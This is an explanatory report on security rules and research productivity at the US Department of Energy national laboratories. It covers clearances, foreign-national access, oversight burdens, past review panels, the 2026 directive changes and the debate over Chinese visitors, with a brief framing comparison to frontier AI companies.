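# Security rules and scientific productivity at the US Department of Energy laboratories, and what the trade-off means for AI development

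## The laboratories and the security rules their scientists work under

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, whose research includes nuclear weapons, particle physics, solar cells and the clean-up of radioactive waste. Some of this work is secret, but much of it is open and involves scientists from all over the world. The rules that protect the secrets also affect whom a laboratory can hire, whom its staff can invite and what they can publish. Since the 1990s, a series of review panels has debated whether those rules drive away good scientists and slow research and, if so, whether the protection justifies these effects. Companies that build frontier AI models now face a similar question, because they too employ many foreign researchers and have technology that other states would like to copy.

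### What the laboratories do and who runs them

Congress ordered a commission to review all 17 laboratories. Its *Executive Report* (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015) put the system at over 55,000 employees and a combined budget of $14.3 billion in fiscal year 2014, of which DOE supplied $11.7 billion. The figures are old, but the structure they describe still holds.

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the weapons laboratories. They report to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of DOE that oversees the nuclear weapons programme. Their main job is to keep existing warheads safe and reliable without test explosions, and they also work on nonproliferation and for the intelligence agencies. The commission's staff figures for the three add up to about 26,000 people, a little under half of the total.

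Another 23,000 or so worked at the ten science laboratories, which belong to DOE's Office of Science. These laboratories operate machines too large for a university to build, such as particle accelerators, x-ray light sources and supercomputers, and over 30,000 academic and industrial scientists use them each year. The remaining four are applied laboratories, one each for renewable energy, fossil energy, nuclear energy and environmental clean-up. The groups overlap somewhat, since several of these fourteen laboratories also do national security work.

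Contractors run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, and the government itself runs the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 formalised it. Some of the contractors are universities, and others are nonprofits, companies or partnerships among them. In principle, as Glauthier and colleagues describe it, the government decides what research the country needs, while the contractor supplies the expert staff and management and works out how to do it.

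Most laboratory scientists work for contractors rather than the federal government. DOE writes its rules as numbered orders, which apply to a contractor's staff through the contract. When DOE cancels an order, the old requirements stay in force at a laboratory until someone changes the contract.

### Hiring and clearance

A clearance is a government finding, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. When a job requires one, the contractor checks applicants' backgrounds before the government does. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Regulation* (2009) requires the contractor to carry out this review before it selects a candidate, and then to send specified results to DOE. DOE dropped a provision in an earlier draft that would have had contractors judge whether the candidate was suitable for a clearance.

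The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022), amended in 2024, allows only trained federal employees to decide who gets a security clearance. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, an outside agency investigates, and a DOE official weighs the report against government-wide guidelines. If the official finds nothing of concern, DOE must grant the clearance. Otherwise, the official can send written questions, pull a credit report, ask for a mental health evaluation or consult counterintelligence staff. If the concern still isn't settled, the case goes to a formal review.

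DOE has its own two grades of clearance, Q and L. A Q clearance gives access to Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information, and to the most sensitive holdings of plutonium and enriched uranium. An L clearance covers Restricted Data at the lowest classification level and quantities of nuclear material that are smaller or less useful for weapons. About 90,000 people hold DOE clearances, according to ClearanceJobs' *Navigating DOE Security Clearance Appeals* (2025). Most of them presumably work at the weapons laboratories, production plants and headquarters. Berkeley Lab's *Security Clearances* (2025) shows that the order also applies at a California science laboratory that describes its research as open and collaborative.

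Only US citizens aged 18 or over can hold a clearance. A non-citizen with rare and urgently needed skills can get a limited authorisation if no qualified citizen is available and a senior DOE official approves the request.

The personnel order does not allow a laboratory to seek clearances to build up a pool of cleared staff, or in anticipation of classified work that nobody has yet specified. The clearance process can therefore start only once there is a particular job to fill.

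It is hard to establish how long a clearance then takes. ClearanceJobs, a news and jobs site for people with clearances, reported 109 days for an initial Top Secret clearance at DOE in the second quarter of fiscal 2023. ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025) reported that two years later DOE had made modest gains in the decision stage, with Top Secret still slower than Secret.

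More recent figures are available for other parts of the government. For defence contractors' staff, ClearanceJobs reported that an initial Top Secret clearance took 243 days in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, made up of 20 days to get started, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. A Secret clearance took 197 days. DOE makes its own clearance decisions, so the 126-day figure may not apply to it. Investigations have been getting faster. The Performance Accountability Council, the federal body in charge of vetting reform, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that the average investigation fell from 157 days to 60 at the Top Secret level and from 68 to 40 at the Secret level. Those averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases, which is an important omission if the concern is losing recruits.

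Official figures for clearance times may also be inaccurate. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, cites a 2023 review which found that several of the seven intelligence organisations it examined did not record or report their processing times accurately. The figures therefore support only a rough estimate of four to eight months for a new weapons scientist.

The Performance Accountability Council estimates, from incomplete agency returns, that roughly 80% of people in vetting across the government can start work on a preliminary decision while they wait. At DOE, though, they can't access classified material until their clearance comes through, apart from a few temporary exceptions. A new hire at a weapons laboratory may therefore spend the first months doing work other than the job they were hired for.

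Vetting continues after a clearance is granted. Automated record checks look for new problems, and cleared staff must report relevant changes in their lives as they happen. A smaller group whose jobs involve direct access to weapons or dangerous nuclear material also enters the Human Reliability Program, which adds medical and psychological monitoring.

### Polygraphs, need to know and publication

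A polygraph is not routine for most cleared scientists. Under the personnel order, every clearance file must contain items such as the access request, and it may also contain a polygraph report. A separate regulation, 10 CFR Part 709, covers polygraphs for counterintelligence, mainly for positions with access to especially sensitive intelligence or weapons information. The Department of Energy (2026) puts its Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence in charge of all counterintelligence work at its sites, including contractor-run sites. The accuracy of the test is disputed.

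The Department of Energy gives nobody access to classified information by virtue of office, position or clearance alone. Each person must also need the particular information for a task, a principle known as need to know or compartmentalisation. Managers and the people who hold the information have to apply this rule from day to day. As a result, two cleared physicists in neighbouring offices may be unable to discuss their work with each other.

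Classified work also runs on separate networks from those that carry ordinary email and reach the internet, so a scientist who does both kinds of work needs two systems and cannot simply copy a file from one to the other. This separation affects cleared staff, but DOE's general cyber security order applies much more widely and appears even in the contract of Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago.

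Each site now decides many of the physical details of its security. On 5 August 2026 the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) replaced eight older orders with one based on risk-based security, meaning strict protection for the most sensitive work and lighter protection for the rest. Each contractor writes a site security plan that covers badges, locks, barriers, prohibited articles and the handling of classified documents. A federal official approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk. It is too early to know what this has changed for scientists, and almost all the evidence about the burden of security comes from the older, more prescriptive rules.

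A paper from a field that includes classified work goes to a classification reviewer before release, even if its author thinks it contains nothing secret. The Department of Energy also relies on reviewing officials to protect some unclassified nuclear information. Each official must know the subject, pass a practical examination and hold a written appointment limited to named topics. The appointment lapses after three years unless the official is tested again. Few people may qualify in a narrow field. Astronomers and particle physicists at the science laboratories will rarely encounter these requirements.

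### Foreign colleagues, travel and the risk matrix

The rules on foreign nationals doing unclassified work constrain the science laboratories most. The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), in force since 31 March 2026, covers employees as well as visitors, and remote access to information as well as physical entry. Anyone without US citizenship counts as a foreign national, including green card holders. Within its list of sensitive countries, DOE applies stricter rules to state sponsors of terrorism and to countries of risk, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

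| Person's nationality | What must happen before access | Who gives final approval |
|---|---|---|
| Country not on the sensitive list | A request on file with a CV and immigration details; record checks only for sensitive subjects or more secure areas | Head of the DOE field office, or the laboratory director by delegation |
| Sensitive list, outside the two stricter groups | Completed record checks, though users of some shared research facilities may start first | The same |
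| Country of risk | Completed record checks, plus enhanced vetting for restricted research areas | The same, or an Under Secretary for restricted areas |
| State sponsor of terrorism | Completed record checks | The Secretary of Energy or a few named deputies for a first request; the site for green card holders |
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, at a weapons laboratory | A case-by-case waiver, with a certification to Congress | The Secretary of Energy or the NNSA Administrator |

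The rule in the last row comes from a 2024 statute, and a laboratory director cannot make exceptions to it. It exempts only the areas of a weapons laboratory open to the general public.

The science and technology risk matrix is a DOE list of research areas, some of them marked as restricted. When someone from a country of risk requests access, the site checks the proposed work against the matrix. If the work falls in a restricted area, the request can proceed only if the head of the DOE field office agrees. It then needs a written case for how the United States would benefit, and goes through two sets of senior officials to an Under Secretary. Counterintelligence staff must finish their enhanced vetting before the final decision. Researchers who come under a user agreement to the big shared facilities outside NNSA are exempt from the matrix review, which is a large exemption because many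 people use those facilities.

The matrix also helps define "sensitive subjects" for foreign nationals of any country. Berkeley Lab's *Sensitive Subjects* lists them as the restricted areas, anything under export control, and certain kinds of protected information about nuclear matters, energy infrastructure and computer vulnerabilities.

The Department of Energy (DOE) recommends filing a request for a foreign national 45 days ahead if the request needs record checks. Reviews seem to take longer in practice. Berkeley Lab asks its staff for 60 days' notice in sensitive-country cases, finds that reviews take nearly that long, and offers no way to expedite them. For other countries it suggests about 21 days. An on-site job interview counts as a visit and needs its own approval, so the laboratory advises managers to hold a video interview first. Each visit needs a new request, even for someone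 approved before, and foreign employees must be reviewed again every two years to keep their jobs. Approval at one laboratory does not carry over to another, whereas a security clearance is valid throughout DOE.

Some of the restrictions apply to foreign scientists who already work at a laboratory. An employee from a country of risk may not host visitors from any sensitive country and must find a colleague to do it. Anyone from a sensitive country needs a waiver to directly supervise a cleared employee.

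DOE's travel order covers official trips abroad by laboratory staff in general, and those with security clearances must also report private trips abroad. Another order restricts staff from joining programmes sponsored by foreign governments, mainly because of concern about schemes to recruit scientists.

### Security is one part of a larger load

Scientists who complain about "the rules" often mean general oversight, very little of which exists to keep secrets. Glauthier and colleagues described a wide oversight burden of contract requirements, local DOE supervision, inspections, requests for data and budgets split into many small allocations.

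Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* lists about fifty DOE orders in force, and only eight or nine of them deal mainly with security. The rest cover things like accelerator safety, aviation, records, pricing, radioactive waste and consultation with Native American tribes. Counting orders is a crude measure, since one order on foreign nationals can take up more time than ten on bookkeeping, and the balance must be different at Los Alamos. Still, most of the paperwork at an open laboratory would remain if DOE abolished every security rule.

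Security rules and the oversight burden are easy to confuse. A physicist who cannot go to a conference in Geneva might blame security when the obstacle is a limit on conference spending. This report counts a rule as a security rule if its purpose is to stop the loss of secrets or sensitive technology, and counts every other rule as part of the oversight burden.

### Four ways a security rule can cost research

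The simplest cost is delay. The laboratory gets the person or the approval it wanted, only later, and someone can count the days.

Exclusion means that a scientist never comes to work at the laboratories. The rules exclude some people explicitly, for example by requiring citizenship for a clearance. They also deter good candidates who read the requirements and apply elsewhere, leaving no record.

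Daily friction is the time staff lose to security rules once they are inside a laboratory, such as when they switch to a second computer, wait for a document to be reviewed, or fill out a new form for a collaborator who visited a few months earlier. Each delay is small, so the total is easy to underestimate or exaggerate.

Morale falls among people who pass every check but still conclude that their employer does not trust them. They may do less work or leave.

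These effects overlap. The delay from a 60-day review becomes an exclusion if the candidate takes a university job in the meantime. Security is also more clearly the cause of some effects than of others. Audits and budget rules also cause delay, friction and bad morale, but they don't bar people for their nationality. A survey showing that scientists are unhappy is therefore weak evidence about security unless it also records their reasons.

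### The panels, 1995 to 2015

Glauthier and colleagues found over 50 earlier reports on the laboratories. These are the main ones for the dispute over security and research:

- 1995: the Galvin task force, on the future of the DOE laboratories.
- 1999: the Chiles Commission, on keeping expertise in nuclear weapons.
- 1999: the Cox Committee of the House of Representatives, on China's acquisition of US technology.
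- 1999: the Rudman panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, on security at DOE.
- 2000: Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, on missing hard drives at Los Alamos.
- 2002: the Hamre Commission, on science and security at DOE.
- 2009: the Stimson Center task force, on the future of the weapons laboratories.
- 2013: a National Research Council committee, on the quality of science at the weapons laboratories.
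- 2014: the Augustine–Mies panel, on the governance of the nuclear weapons enterprise.
- 2015: the Glauthier–Cohon commission, on the effectiveness of all 17 laboratories.

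## The case that oversight and security burdens weaken the laboratories

The Galvin task force of 1995, the Augustine–Mies panel of 2014 and the 2015 commission on all 17 laboratories agreed that heavy government control was making the laboratories less effective. Most of their complaints were about the oversight burden, and surprisingly few were about security rules. In 2013, a National Research Council committee gave a favourable assessment of the quality of science at the weapons laboratories, which limits how much damage anyone can attribute to the rules.

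### A cycle of failure and control

Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues (2015), in *Volume 1* of their commission's final report, trace the trouble to a self-reinforcing loss of trust between DOE and its laboratories, for which they blame both sides. In their account, a few laboratories have conspicuous failures in security, safety or project management, and DOE and Congress respond with tighter controls, often on every laboratory and not just the ones that failed. Some laboratories then keep quiet about their contacts with Congress and other agencies, report problems late and start new programmes without telling DOE. DOE no longer expects to hear about problems in time, so it adds milestones, spending limits and instructions on how to do the work.

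The Galvin task force had described much the same broken trust twenty years earlier and had also accused the laboratories of "excessive scrambling" for work in new mission areas. Glauthier and colleagues repeat the criticism and add that laboratories competing over a new field tend to hide their plans from one another. Neither panel thought DOE should simply leave the laboratories alone.

The Augustine–Mies panel, which studied the nuclear weapons programme, put much of the blame on the contracts. DOE pays the contractor an incentive fee based on an evaluation of its performance. According to figures from Glauthier and colleagues, the available fee was $63.4 million at Los Alamos, or 3.17% of its DOE budget, and $45.9 million at Livermore. To justify payments like these, officials look for tasks they can mark as complete, and the contractor's managers learn to focus on them. The panel concluded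 that this arrangement encouraged officials to supervise small matters instead of judging overall performance.

The 2015 commission agreed and recommended a fixed fee. Its precedent was the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which NASA had moved to a fixed fee about six years earlier. Staff there welcomed the drop in bureaucracy. One laboratory's opinion of its own contract is weak evidence, but it is plausible that a fixed fee reduces bureaucracy.

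Both panels also found that DOE did too little to develop technical and managerial skills among its own officials. This may help explain the style of supervision, since an official who can't judge an experiment can still check whether its paperwork is complete. The panels were not entirely independent, however, because Norman Augustine co-chaired the first and also sat on the second.

### Hiring experts and telling them how to work

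For the 2015 review, the nine commissioners visited all 17 laboratories, interviewed staff at more than 100 offices in government and elsewhere, heard 85 witnesses at public meetings and read the earlier reports. Their conclusions were unanimous. Much of this evidence is testimony from people who work under the rules, who know them best but also have the most to gain from lighter ones.

The commission's central argument is that when DOE prescribes a contractor's practices, it pays for the contractor's judgment but forbids the contractor to use it. DOE could run the laboratories with federal employees, as it does at one of them, but it hires universities and companies because it wants their scientific and business practices. Glauthier and colleagues conclude that prescribing those practices "completely undermines the model". By their account, DOE became more prescriptive towards every laboratory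 after criticism of a few contractors for poor management.

Many of the rules that critics object to cover ordinary operations, such as office work and construction, rather than weapons or classified information. DOE had written its own requirements for human resources, business services and other office functions, where ordinary law and good practice would have been enough. In construction, some industry standards were more up to date than DOE's equivalents, so a subcontractor whose workers had trained on the newer standard could put the laboratory in technical breach of its contract.

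*Volume 2* (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015) sorts burdensome requirements into four categories: prescriptive and transactional, redundant and outdated, bureaucratic and unnecessary, and nuclear requirements that spill over into non-nuclear work. This spillover matters most to the science laboratories, which can end up following rules that DOE wrote with plutonium in mind.

Layers of approval add to the burden. A request may pass through several offices, any of which can refuse it, but only the top one can approve it. Glauthier and colleagues note that each layer also adds its own margin of safety. If four officials in turn each raise a safety margin by 10%, the final margin is about 46% larger than the one the engineer proposed. A task force of DOE's advisory board counted six groups involved in managing a laboratory, including the contractor, the local site office, the headquarters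 offices that fund the work and DOE's inspectors.

The laboratories receive their money in small pieces. In fiscal 2014 Congress divided the weapons appropriation into 70 lines, and DOE divided those into 321 budget codes. At individual sites the money was split into 1,278 pots, or 2,369 including funds from earlier years. Moving a large sum between the main weapons lines required approval from Congress, which took three to six months. The Office of Science, whose work is mostly open, had 2,120 pots on the same measure, so secrecy is not the cause of this fragmentation.

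### Evidence of burden and evidence of harm

The commission asked every laboratory to list the audits, inspections, reviews and other outside assessments it underwent in fiscal 2014. Glauthier and colleagues found burdensome or duplicate assessments at almost all of the laboratories, with more at the weapons laboratories than elsewhere. Their count excludes lighter "walkthroughs", and Livermore's site office alone did over 1,000 of those a year.

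These data are a rough guide. Each assessment counts once, whether it took an afternoon or several months, and it counts in fiscal 2014 if it was open for any part of that year. The published categories group assessments by who did them (local DOE staff, other DOE offices or outside bodies) and do not separate security from safety or finance. DOE's independent assessment office covers both safety and security, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the load came from protecting secrets. Weapons laboratories also have more hazards to inspect.

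Requests for information also drew complaints. DOE offices often sent the same question to five or all 17 laboratories when one laboratory could have answered it. The Office of Science had reduced the problem by putting one person in charge of requests to its ten laboratories.

Glauthier and colleagues call the staff time this takes a "stealth overhead" and expect significant savings from reform, but Volume 1 does not estimate the hours or dollars. The commission still judged the laboratories' work to be of high quality. It agreed with the National Research Council committee, which had found science and engineering at the weapons laboratories healthy and vibrant.

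The laboratories were not isolated either. About three quarters of their more than 300,000 journal publications over a decade had a co-author from outside the laboratory system. That figure combines open and secret laboratories and includes only work that staff could publish, so it reveals little about classified physics. Still, these findings narrow the commission's claim to one that is harder to test, that good laboratories would do even better under lighter control.

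The closest comparison is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, the only DOE laboratory the government runs itself. Glauthier and colleagues judged that its research had not consistently matched that of the best laboratories, and they asked DOE to consider handing it to a contractor. But only about a tenth of the laboratory's funding supports its own research, and the rest goes to outside work and programme management. This division of funding could explain the weaker record just as well as federal control does.

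### How far the argument reaches security

The commission was cautious about security. Its seventh recommendation would let the laboratories follow federal, state and national standards instead of DOE's own, but only for "non-nuclear, non-high-hazard, unclassified activities". Glauthier and colleagues consider it appropriate for DOE to write special requirements for nuclear, high-hazard and classified work. A weapons designer would still need a clearance and have to use a separate classified network. None of the 36 recommendations mentions clearances, polygraphs or checks on foreign visitors.

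A broad reading of the seventh recommendation could include the rules on foreign nationals, because they govern unclassified work, but the commission's own examples concern office functions and construction. The commission came closest to addressing those rules when it endorsed a DOE working group that was looking for low-risk requirements, such as approvals for foreign travel, to drop at some laboratories.

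In comparing costs, the commission counted the weapons laboratories' spending on safeguards and security as overhead. For every $100 spent directly on research and other work, these laboratories spent another $85 on overhead, compared with $58 at the other laboratories and $57 at leading research universities. Glauthier and colleagues think the laboratory figures should be about ten dollars higher to allow for differences in accounting. They call the gap understandable given the nuclear and classified work, but they did not ask whether the same protection could cost less.

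The commission also draws only a modest link between security and recruitment. A clearance can take a year or longer, so the weapons laboratories need unclassified work for new recruits to do in the meantime. Glauthier and colleagues use this to argue for more discretionary research money. Around 2010, such money paid for over half of the postdoctoral researchers at each of the three weapons laboratories. They don't propose faster or fewer clearances, and Volume 1 contains no evidence that security rules drive scientists away.

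Volume 1 links recruitment to other problems, such as run-down buildings and limits on conference travel. The travel limits date from 2012, after a scandal over conference spending at another federal agency. Staff complained about them on every laboratory visit the commission made, and many scientists had stopped submitting papers because they feared they would not get approval to attend. This is the commission's clearest account of a rule getting in the way of science, and the rule was meant to save money.

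A defender of this position can extend it to security. If long chains of approval make people too cautious about buildings and budgets, they probably also make people too cautious about admitting foreign visitors to restricted research areas, especially since an official who lets in a spy will suffer more than one who turns away a good scientist. The commission did not make this argument, although the Hamre commission had blamed badly designed security rules in 2002.

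### The objection that some laboratories need more oversight

In *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, rejects the commission's view that excessive oversight is the main problem. POGO accepts that red tape may be hurting productivity, but doubts that the commission's proposals would improve the governance of DOE's "most troubled labs".

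The commission's evidence partly supports this objection, especially at the weapons laboratories. Glauthier and colleagues want DOE to rely more on contractor assurance systems, under which a laboratory measures its own performance and DOE's staff concentrate on high-risk operations. Some site offices had halved their staff where such a system worked well. But NNSA worried that the systems at its laboratories were not mature enough to replace on-site inspections, and GAO had found that NNSA lacked full guidance on how to use the information from them. If a laboratory's checks on itself are unreliable and it also hides problems from DOE, having fewer inspectors could let a failure go unnoticed until it is serious.

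The commission replies that a laboratory's freedom should depend on its performance. Laboratories that earned DOE's trust would get more freedom, while the rest would stay under heavier control. Glauthier and colleagues would also confine the penalty for a failure to the laboratory responsible. A troubled laboratory would gain no freedom until it improved, which answers much of POGO's objection. But the plan does not specify who decides that a laboratory has improved, or on what evidence, if the main source of information is the laboratory itself.

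A second reply is that more rules do not guarantee more control. DOE's project management rules had been sound for over 15 years, yet some of its largest projects still ran late and far over budget. Glauthier and colleagues found that managers had too often followed the procedures in form but not in substance. POGO could also cite this history in its favor, because the commission recommended applying the existing rules with more discipline.

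Some evidence suggests that trust between DOE and its laboratories can recover. Glauthier and colleagues name Pacific Northwest and Brookhaven, both science laboratories, as having much better relations with DOE in 2015 than ten years earlier. They give no comparable example from the weapons laboratories, where a mistake would do the most harm and where they found the heaviest load of assessments.

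### DOE's response

*Making the National Labs More Effective* (Conover, 2016) reported that Glauthier told two congressional hearings in autumn 2015 that the relationship between DOE and the laboratories was "broken". DOE published a formal response in February 2016. According to *DOE Responds to Commission Finding Dysfunctional Relationship Between Department and National Labs* (Ambrose, 2016), DOE and two of its advisory bodies largely agreed with the commission. DOE also published a letter that reviews the 36 recommendations and credits the commission with "extensive fact finding" (Department of Energy, 2016).

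The commission judged that none of the earlier reports had brought about comprehensive change, and Glauthier and colleagues feared that a new administration would let recent improvements lapse. DOE did include the executive summaries of the 2014 and 2015 reports, along with its response, in its transition book for that administration (Department of Energy, 2017).

A larger change came in March 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued an order that eased rules on construction and workforce policy. According to *DOE eases regulation of national laboratories* (Zhang, 2025), the order drew on suggestions from the directors of all 17 laboratories. The directors praised it. The leading Democrats on the committees that fund DOE worried that weaker oversight of big construction projects would cause delays and cost overruns, and asked GAO to look into it.

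### The directives of August 2026

DOE then rewrote the orders themselves. In May 2026 a deputy director of Los Alamos told the county council that DOE was reviewing roughly 80 of them, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026). By 13 August DOE had revised or cancelled about 58 in a first phase. Berkeley Lab's contract contained 34 of these, according to the laboratory's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), and the laboratory expected to spend the following weeks and months updating its policies and training to match.

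In *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), the Department of Energy presents its changes to laboratory operations as a response to more than thirty years of outside recommendations. The department promises scientists more time for research but does not estimate how much.

Fermilab's contract, which gives a good idea of what changed, records 26 new or revised orders dated 18 August 2026 and removes eight others, though a few of the 26 may be older revisions that reached the contract late. Most have little to do with security and cover subjects such as quality assurance, official travel, contractors' human resources and work for other agencies, several of which the 2015 commission had complained about. The Department of Energy also revised the rules for discretionary research money. One stated purpose of its *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026)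 is to give laboratory directors broad flexibility in running that programme.

Some neighbours of the weapons sites objected to Project Velocity before DOE had finished it. Tri-Valley CAREs' *DOE Moving Forward with Project Velocity* warns that DOE is trading protection for speed just as NNSA expands production of plutonium weapon cores. The group is concerned about accidents and contamination, not leaks of secrets.

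However, the new risk-based order replaced eight security orders, some of them recent. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program Management Operations* (2024), which covered matters such as classified visits and foreign ownership of contractors, had been in place for less than two years.

Contractors remain responsible for security under the new order. An approved site security plan has the same legal force as a Department of Energy order, and a contractor that breaks the rules on classified information can face a civil penalty. NNSA sites must still start from a common official description of the attackers they should be able to resist, while other sites can adapt their assumptions to local conditions. Contractors must also keep as few people as possible in the Human Reliability Program, which could spare some staff its medical and psychological monitoring.

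DOE revised at least two more security orders on the same day, both specific to nuclear weapons. *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) covers data on the features that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, and *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) covers the security of the weapons themselves.

| Area of security | What happened in August 2026 |
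|---|---|
| Guards, barriers, classified documents and nuclear material accounts | One risk-based order took the place of eight |
| Nuclear weapons and the data on their use controls | DOE revised two orders |
| Clearances | No change; a separate order still applies |
| Foreign nationals in unclassified work | No change; DOE had already replaced this order in March |
| Insider threat | No change; a separate order still applies |
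| Counterintelligence and cyber security | No change in Fermilab's contract |

Scientists at the weapons laboratories may eventually see different rules about badges or locked rooms, but applicants waiting for a clearance and Chinese physicists hoping to visit Berkeley face the same requirements as before August.

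## The case that the laboratories are too open

Several senators think the rules on foreign nationals, which DOE left unchanged in August 2026, are far too weak. Their complaint reflects an older argument that because scientists build careers by sharing results, laboratories that run themselves will neglect secrecy until someone outside makes them take it seriously.

### The Rudman panel

On 8 March 1999, Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American weapons scientist, after newspapers reported suspicions that China had obtained a US warhead design from the laboratory. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and in September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information.

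On 18 March 1999 President Clinton asked his Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to examine security at the weapons laboratories. A four-member panel under the board's chairman, former senator Warren Rudman, reported three months later. The panel drew on more than 100 interviews, over 700 documents and visits to five sites, including all three weapons laboratories (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999). Senior officials spoke on condition of anonymity, which probably made them franker but means outsiders cannot check who said what.

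The panel listed the security problems DOE had when it was created in 1977. Los Alamos had documents on the most advanced warhead designs on library shelves open to the public. Staff got little or no training about espionage, and DOE kept inexact records of its nuclear materials. According to the panel, every problem on its list was still there twenty years later, and most remained in 1999.

DOE knew about its problems from scores of critical reports by GAO, the intelligence agencies, outside consultants and its own inspector general. It had responded with a major reorganisation every two or three years, but the same problems kept coming back. Even when Clinton signed a directive ordering security changes, officials complied late and grudgingly. The panel described "a staggering pattern of denial" and concluded that DOE could not reform itself, even under an energetic Secretary.

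The Rudman panel shared some of the complaints about oversight. It criticised tangled chains of command and laboratories that competed for contracts, and it wanted the weapons programme to have more autonomy and less bureaucracy. Unlike the oversight critics, it also faulted some of the scientists, who it thought treated the protection of nuclear knowledge with "either fatalism or naiveté". It therefore expected laws and organisation charts to matter less than the attitudes of the people who ran the laboratories each day. The panel still proposed a new organisation, either a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE or a fully independent one, and Congress chose the first when it created NNSA that autumn.

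The panel also saw benefits in openness. It attributed the laboratories' vitality largely to their ability to recruit "from the widest possible pool", and it wanted them to keep using the expertise of immigrant scientists. It also wanted the weapons laboratories to stay in contact with outside researchers on unclassified work, because it thought isolation would eventually harm both science and security.

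The panel thought the country could have both good science and good security. It pointed to NASA and to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which had produced good science with a respectable security record, and called the contrast with DOE "a controlled experiment of a sort". The comparison is loose, because neither agency designs nuclear warheads, which gave foreign spies different reasons to target them, and because DARPA pays outside organisations to do most of its research.

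The evidence of carelessness was also much stronger than the evidence of losses. On espionage, the panel said only that some very damaging compromises "may have occurred", and it added that counterintelligence often deals in probabilities.

### The argument in 2025

The case now covers much more than warheads. Its fullest statement is in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), the transcript of a hearing on 20 February 2025. All three witnesses agreed that the concern extends to unclassified work in fields such as AI, biotechnology and solar cells.

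The main witness for tighter rules was Paul Dabbar, DOE's Under Secretary for Science in the first Trump administration. He testified that when he took office, DOE policy let laboratory researchers work for the Chinese government at the same time. DOE then banned participation in Chinese talent programmes and created the risk matrix. Dabbar also mentioned the discovery of "joint nuclear weapons work" at one laboratory, but gave no details. Senator Martin Heinrich, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that he could not properly answer some of the testimony in public because Congress normally discusses these matters in classified sessions. The public argument therefore has few cases that anyone can check and relies more on how China's legal system and DOE's approval process work.

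Chinese law can compel citizens to hand over information to the state. On this argument, a scientist can be a security risk without being a spy or disloyal. Senator James Risch said that a visiting student or engineer may have no bad intentions, but that the Communist Party debriefs people when they go home and punishes the families of those who defect. He cited no source for this. If he is right, vetting cannot remove the risk, because a background check can find existing ties to an army or intelligence service but cannot predict what the state will demand later.

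The legal argument, however, implies broader bans than its supporters propose. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee maintain that the duty binds every Chinese citizen, wherever that person lives, but the bans they support exempt those with green cards. The exemption makes sense only if some Chinese citizens are less likely than others to comply, and in that case evidence about the individual matters as well as nationality.

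Access is not reciprocal either. Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked how many American scientists get into equivalent sites in China and Russia. No witness had a figure, and Cotton asserted that there was "zero reciprocity". Geraldine Richmond, Dabbar's successor under President Biden, said later in the hearing that she had visited Chinese laboratories in 2010. A lack of reciprocity weakens the case for the exchange because the United States learns less in return, though it doesn't make a Chinese visitor more dangerous. Anna Puglisi, a former national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, said China was also restricting access to its data and academic papers.

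Dabbar also complained about who approves visits. In his time, he said, decisions on Chinese visitors had to come up to his level, but he understood from conversations with DOE that much of this authority had since passed to the laboratories. A Chinese employee could then recommend a group of visitors from China, he said, and the laboratory could admit them without asking Washington. Heinrich asked him for specific examples. Cotton pointed to incentives, saying that most laboratory directors are scientists, their laboratories compete for talent and prestige, and a visitor rejected by one laboratory can apply to another. He also blamed a naive commitment to open science. The Rudman panel had taken a similar view of the laboratories' culture 26 years earlier.

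Richmond described the same process more favourably. Laboratory leaders and counterintelligence officers considered each case together, and any disagreement went up to the Under Secretary. No worrying case reached her. Both accounts could be true, because cases go to Washington only when local officials disagree. Dabbar objects to the same arrangement that Richmond found reassuring.

Dabbar and Mike Lee also disagreed with Richmond about whether security had weakened. The Rudman panel had predicted that later Secretaries would lose interest in security and that the bureaucracy would undo the reforms of 1999. Dabbar and Lee described a similar decline after 2021, whereas Richmond said the Biden administration had tightened the controls it inherited.

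DOE's March 2026 order addresses only part of Dabbar's complaint, because a director with delegated authority can still approve a Chinese national for unrestricted work at a science laboratory.

### What the visitor figures count

Cotton told the hearing that one in five foreign scientists in the laboratories was Chinese or Russian, or about 8,000 out of 40,000. The numbers come from his committee and cover fiscal year 2023. The committee said these people "were granted access to the premises, information, or technology" of the laboratories, as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). That can include someone who only logged in from abroad, and it counts a half-day visitor the same as a researcher who stays for years. Ambrose (2024), in *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia*,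 presumed that many of the visits were to the big shared research facilities.

In June 2026, Cotton and Senator Mike Lee sent Energy Secretary Chris Wright a letter with DOE data for fiscal 2025 that divide access by type (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). An earlier letter, reported by the trade site MeriTalk, gave a single total for fiscal 2024.

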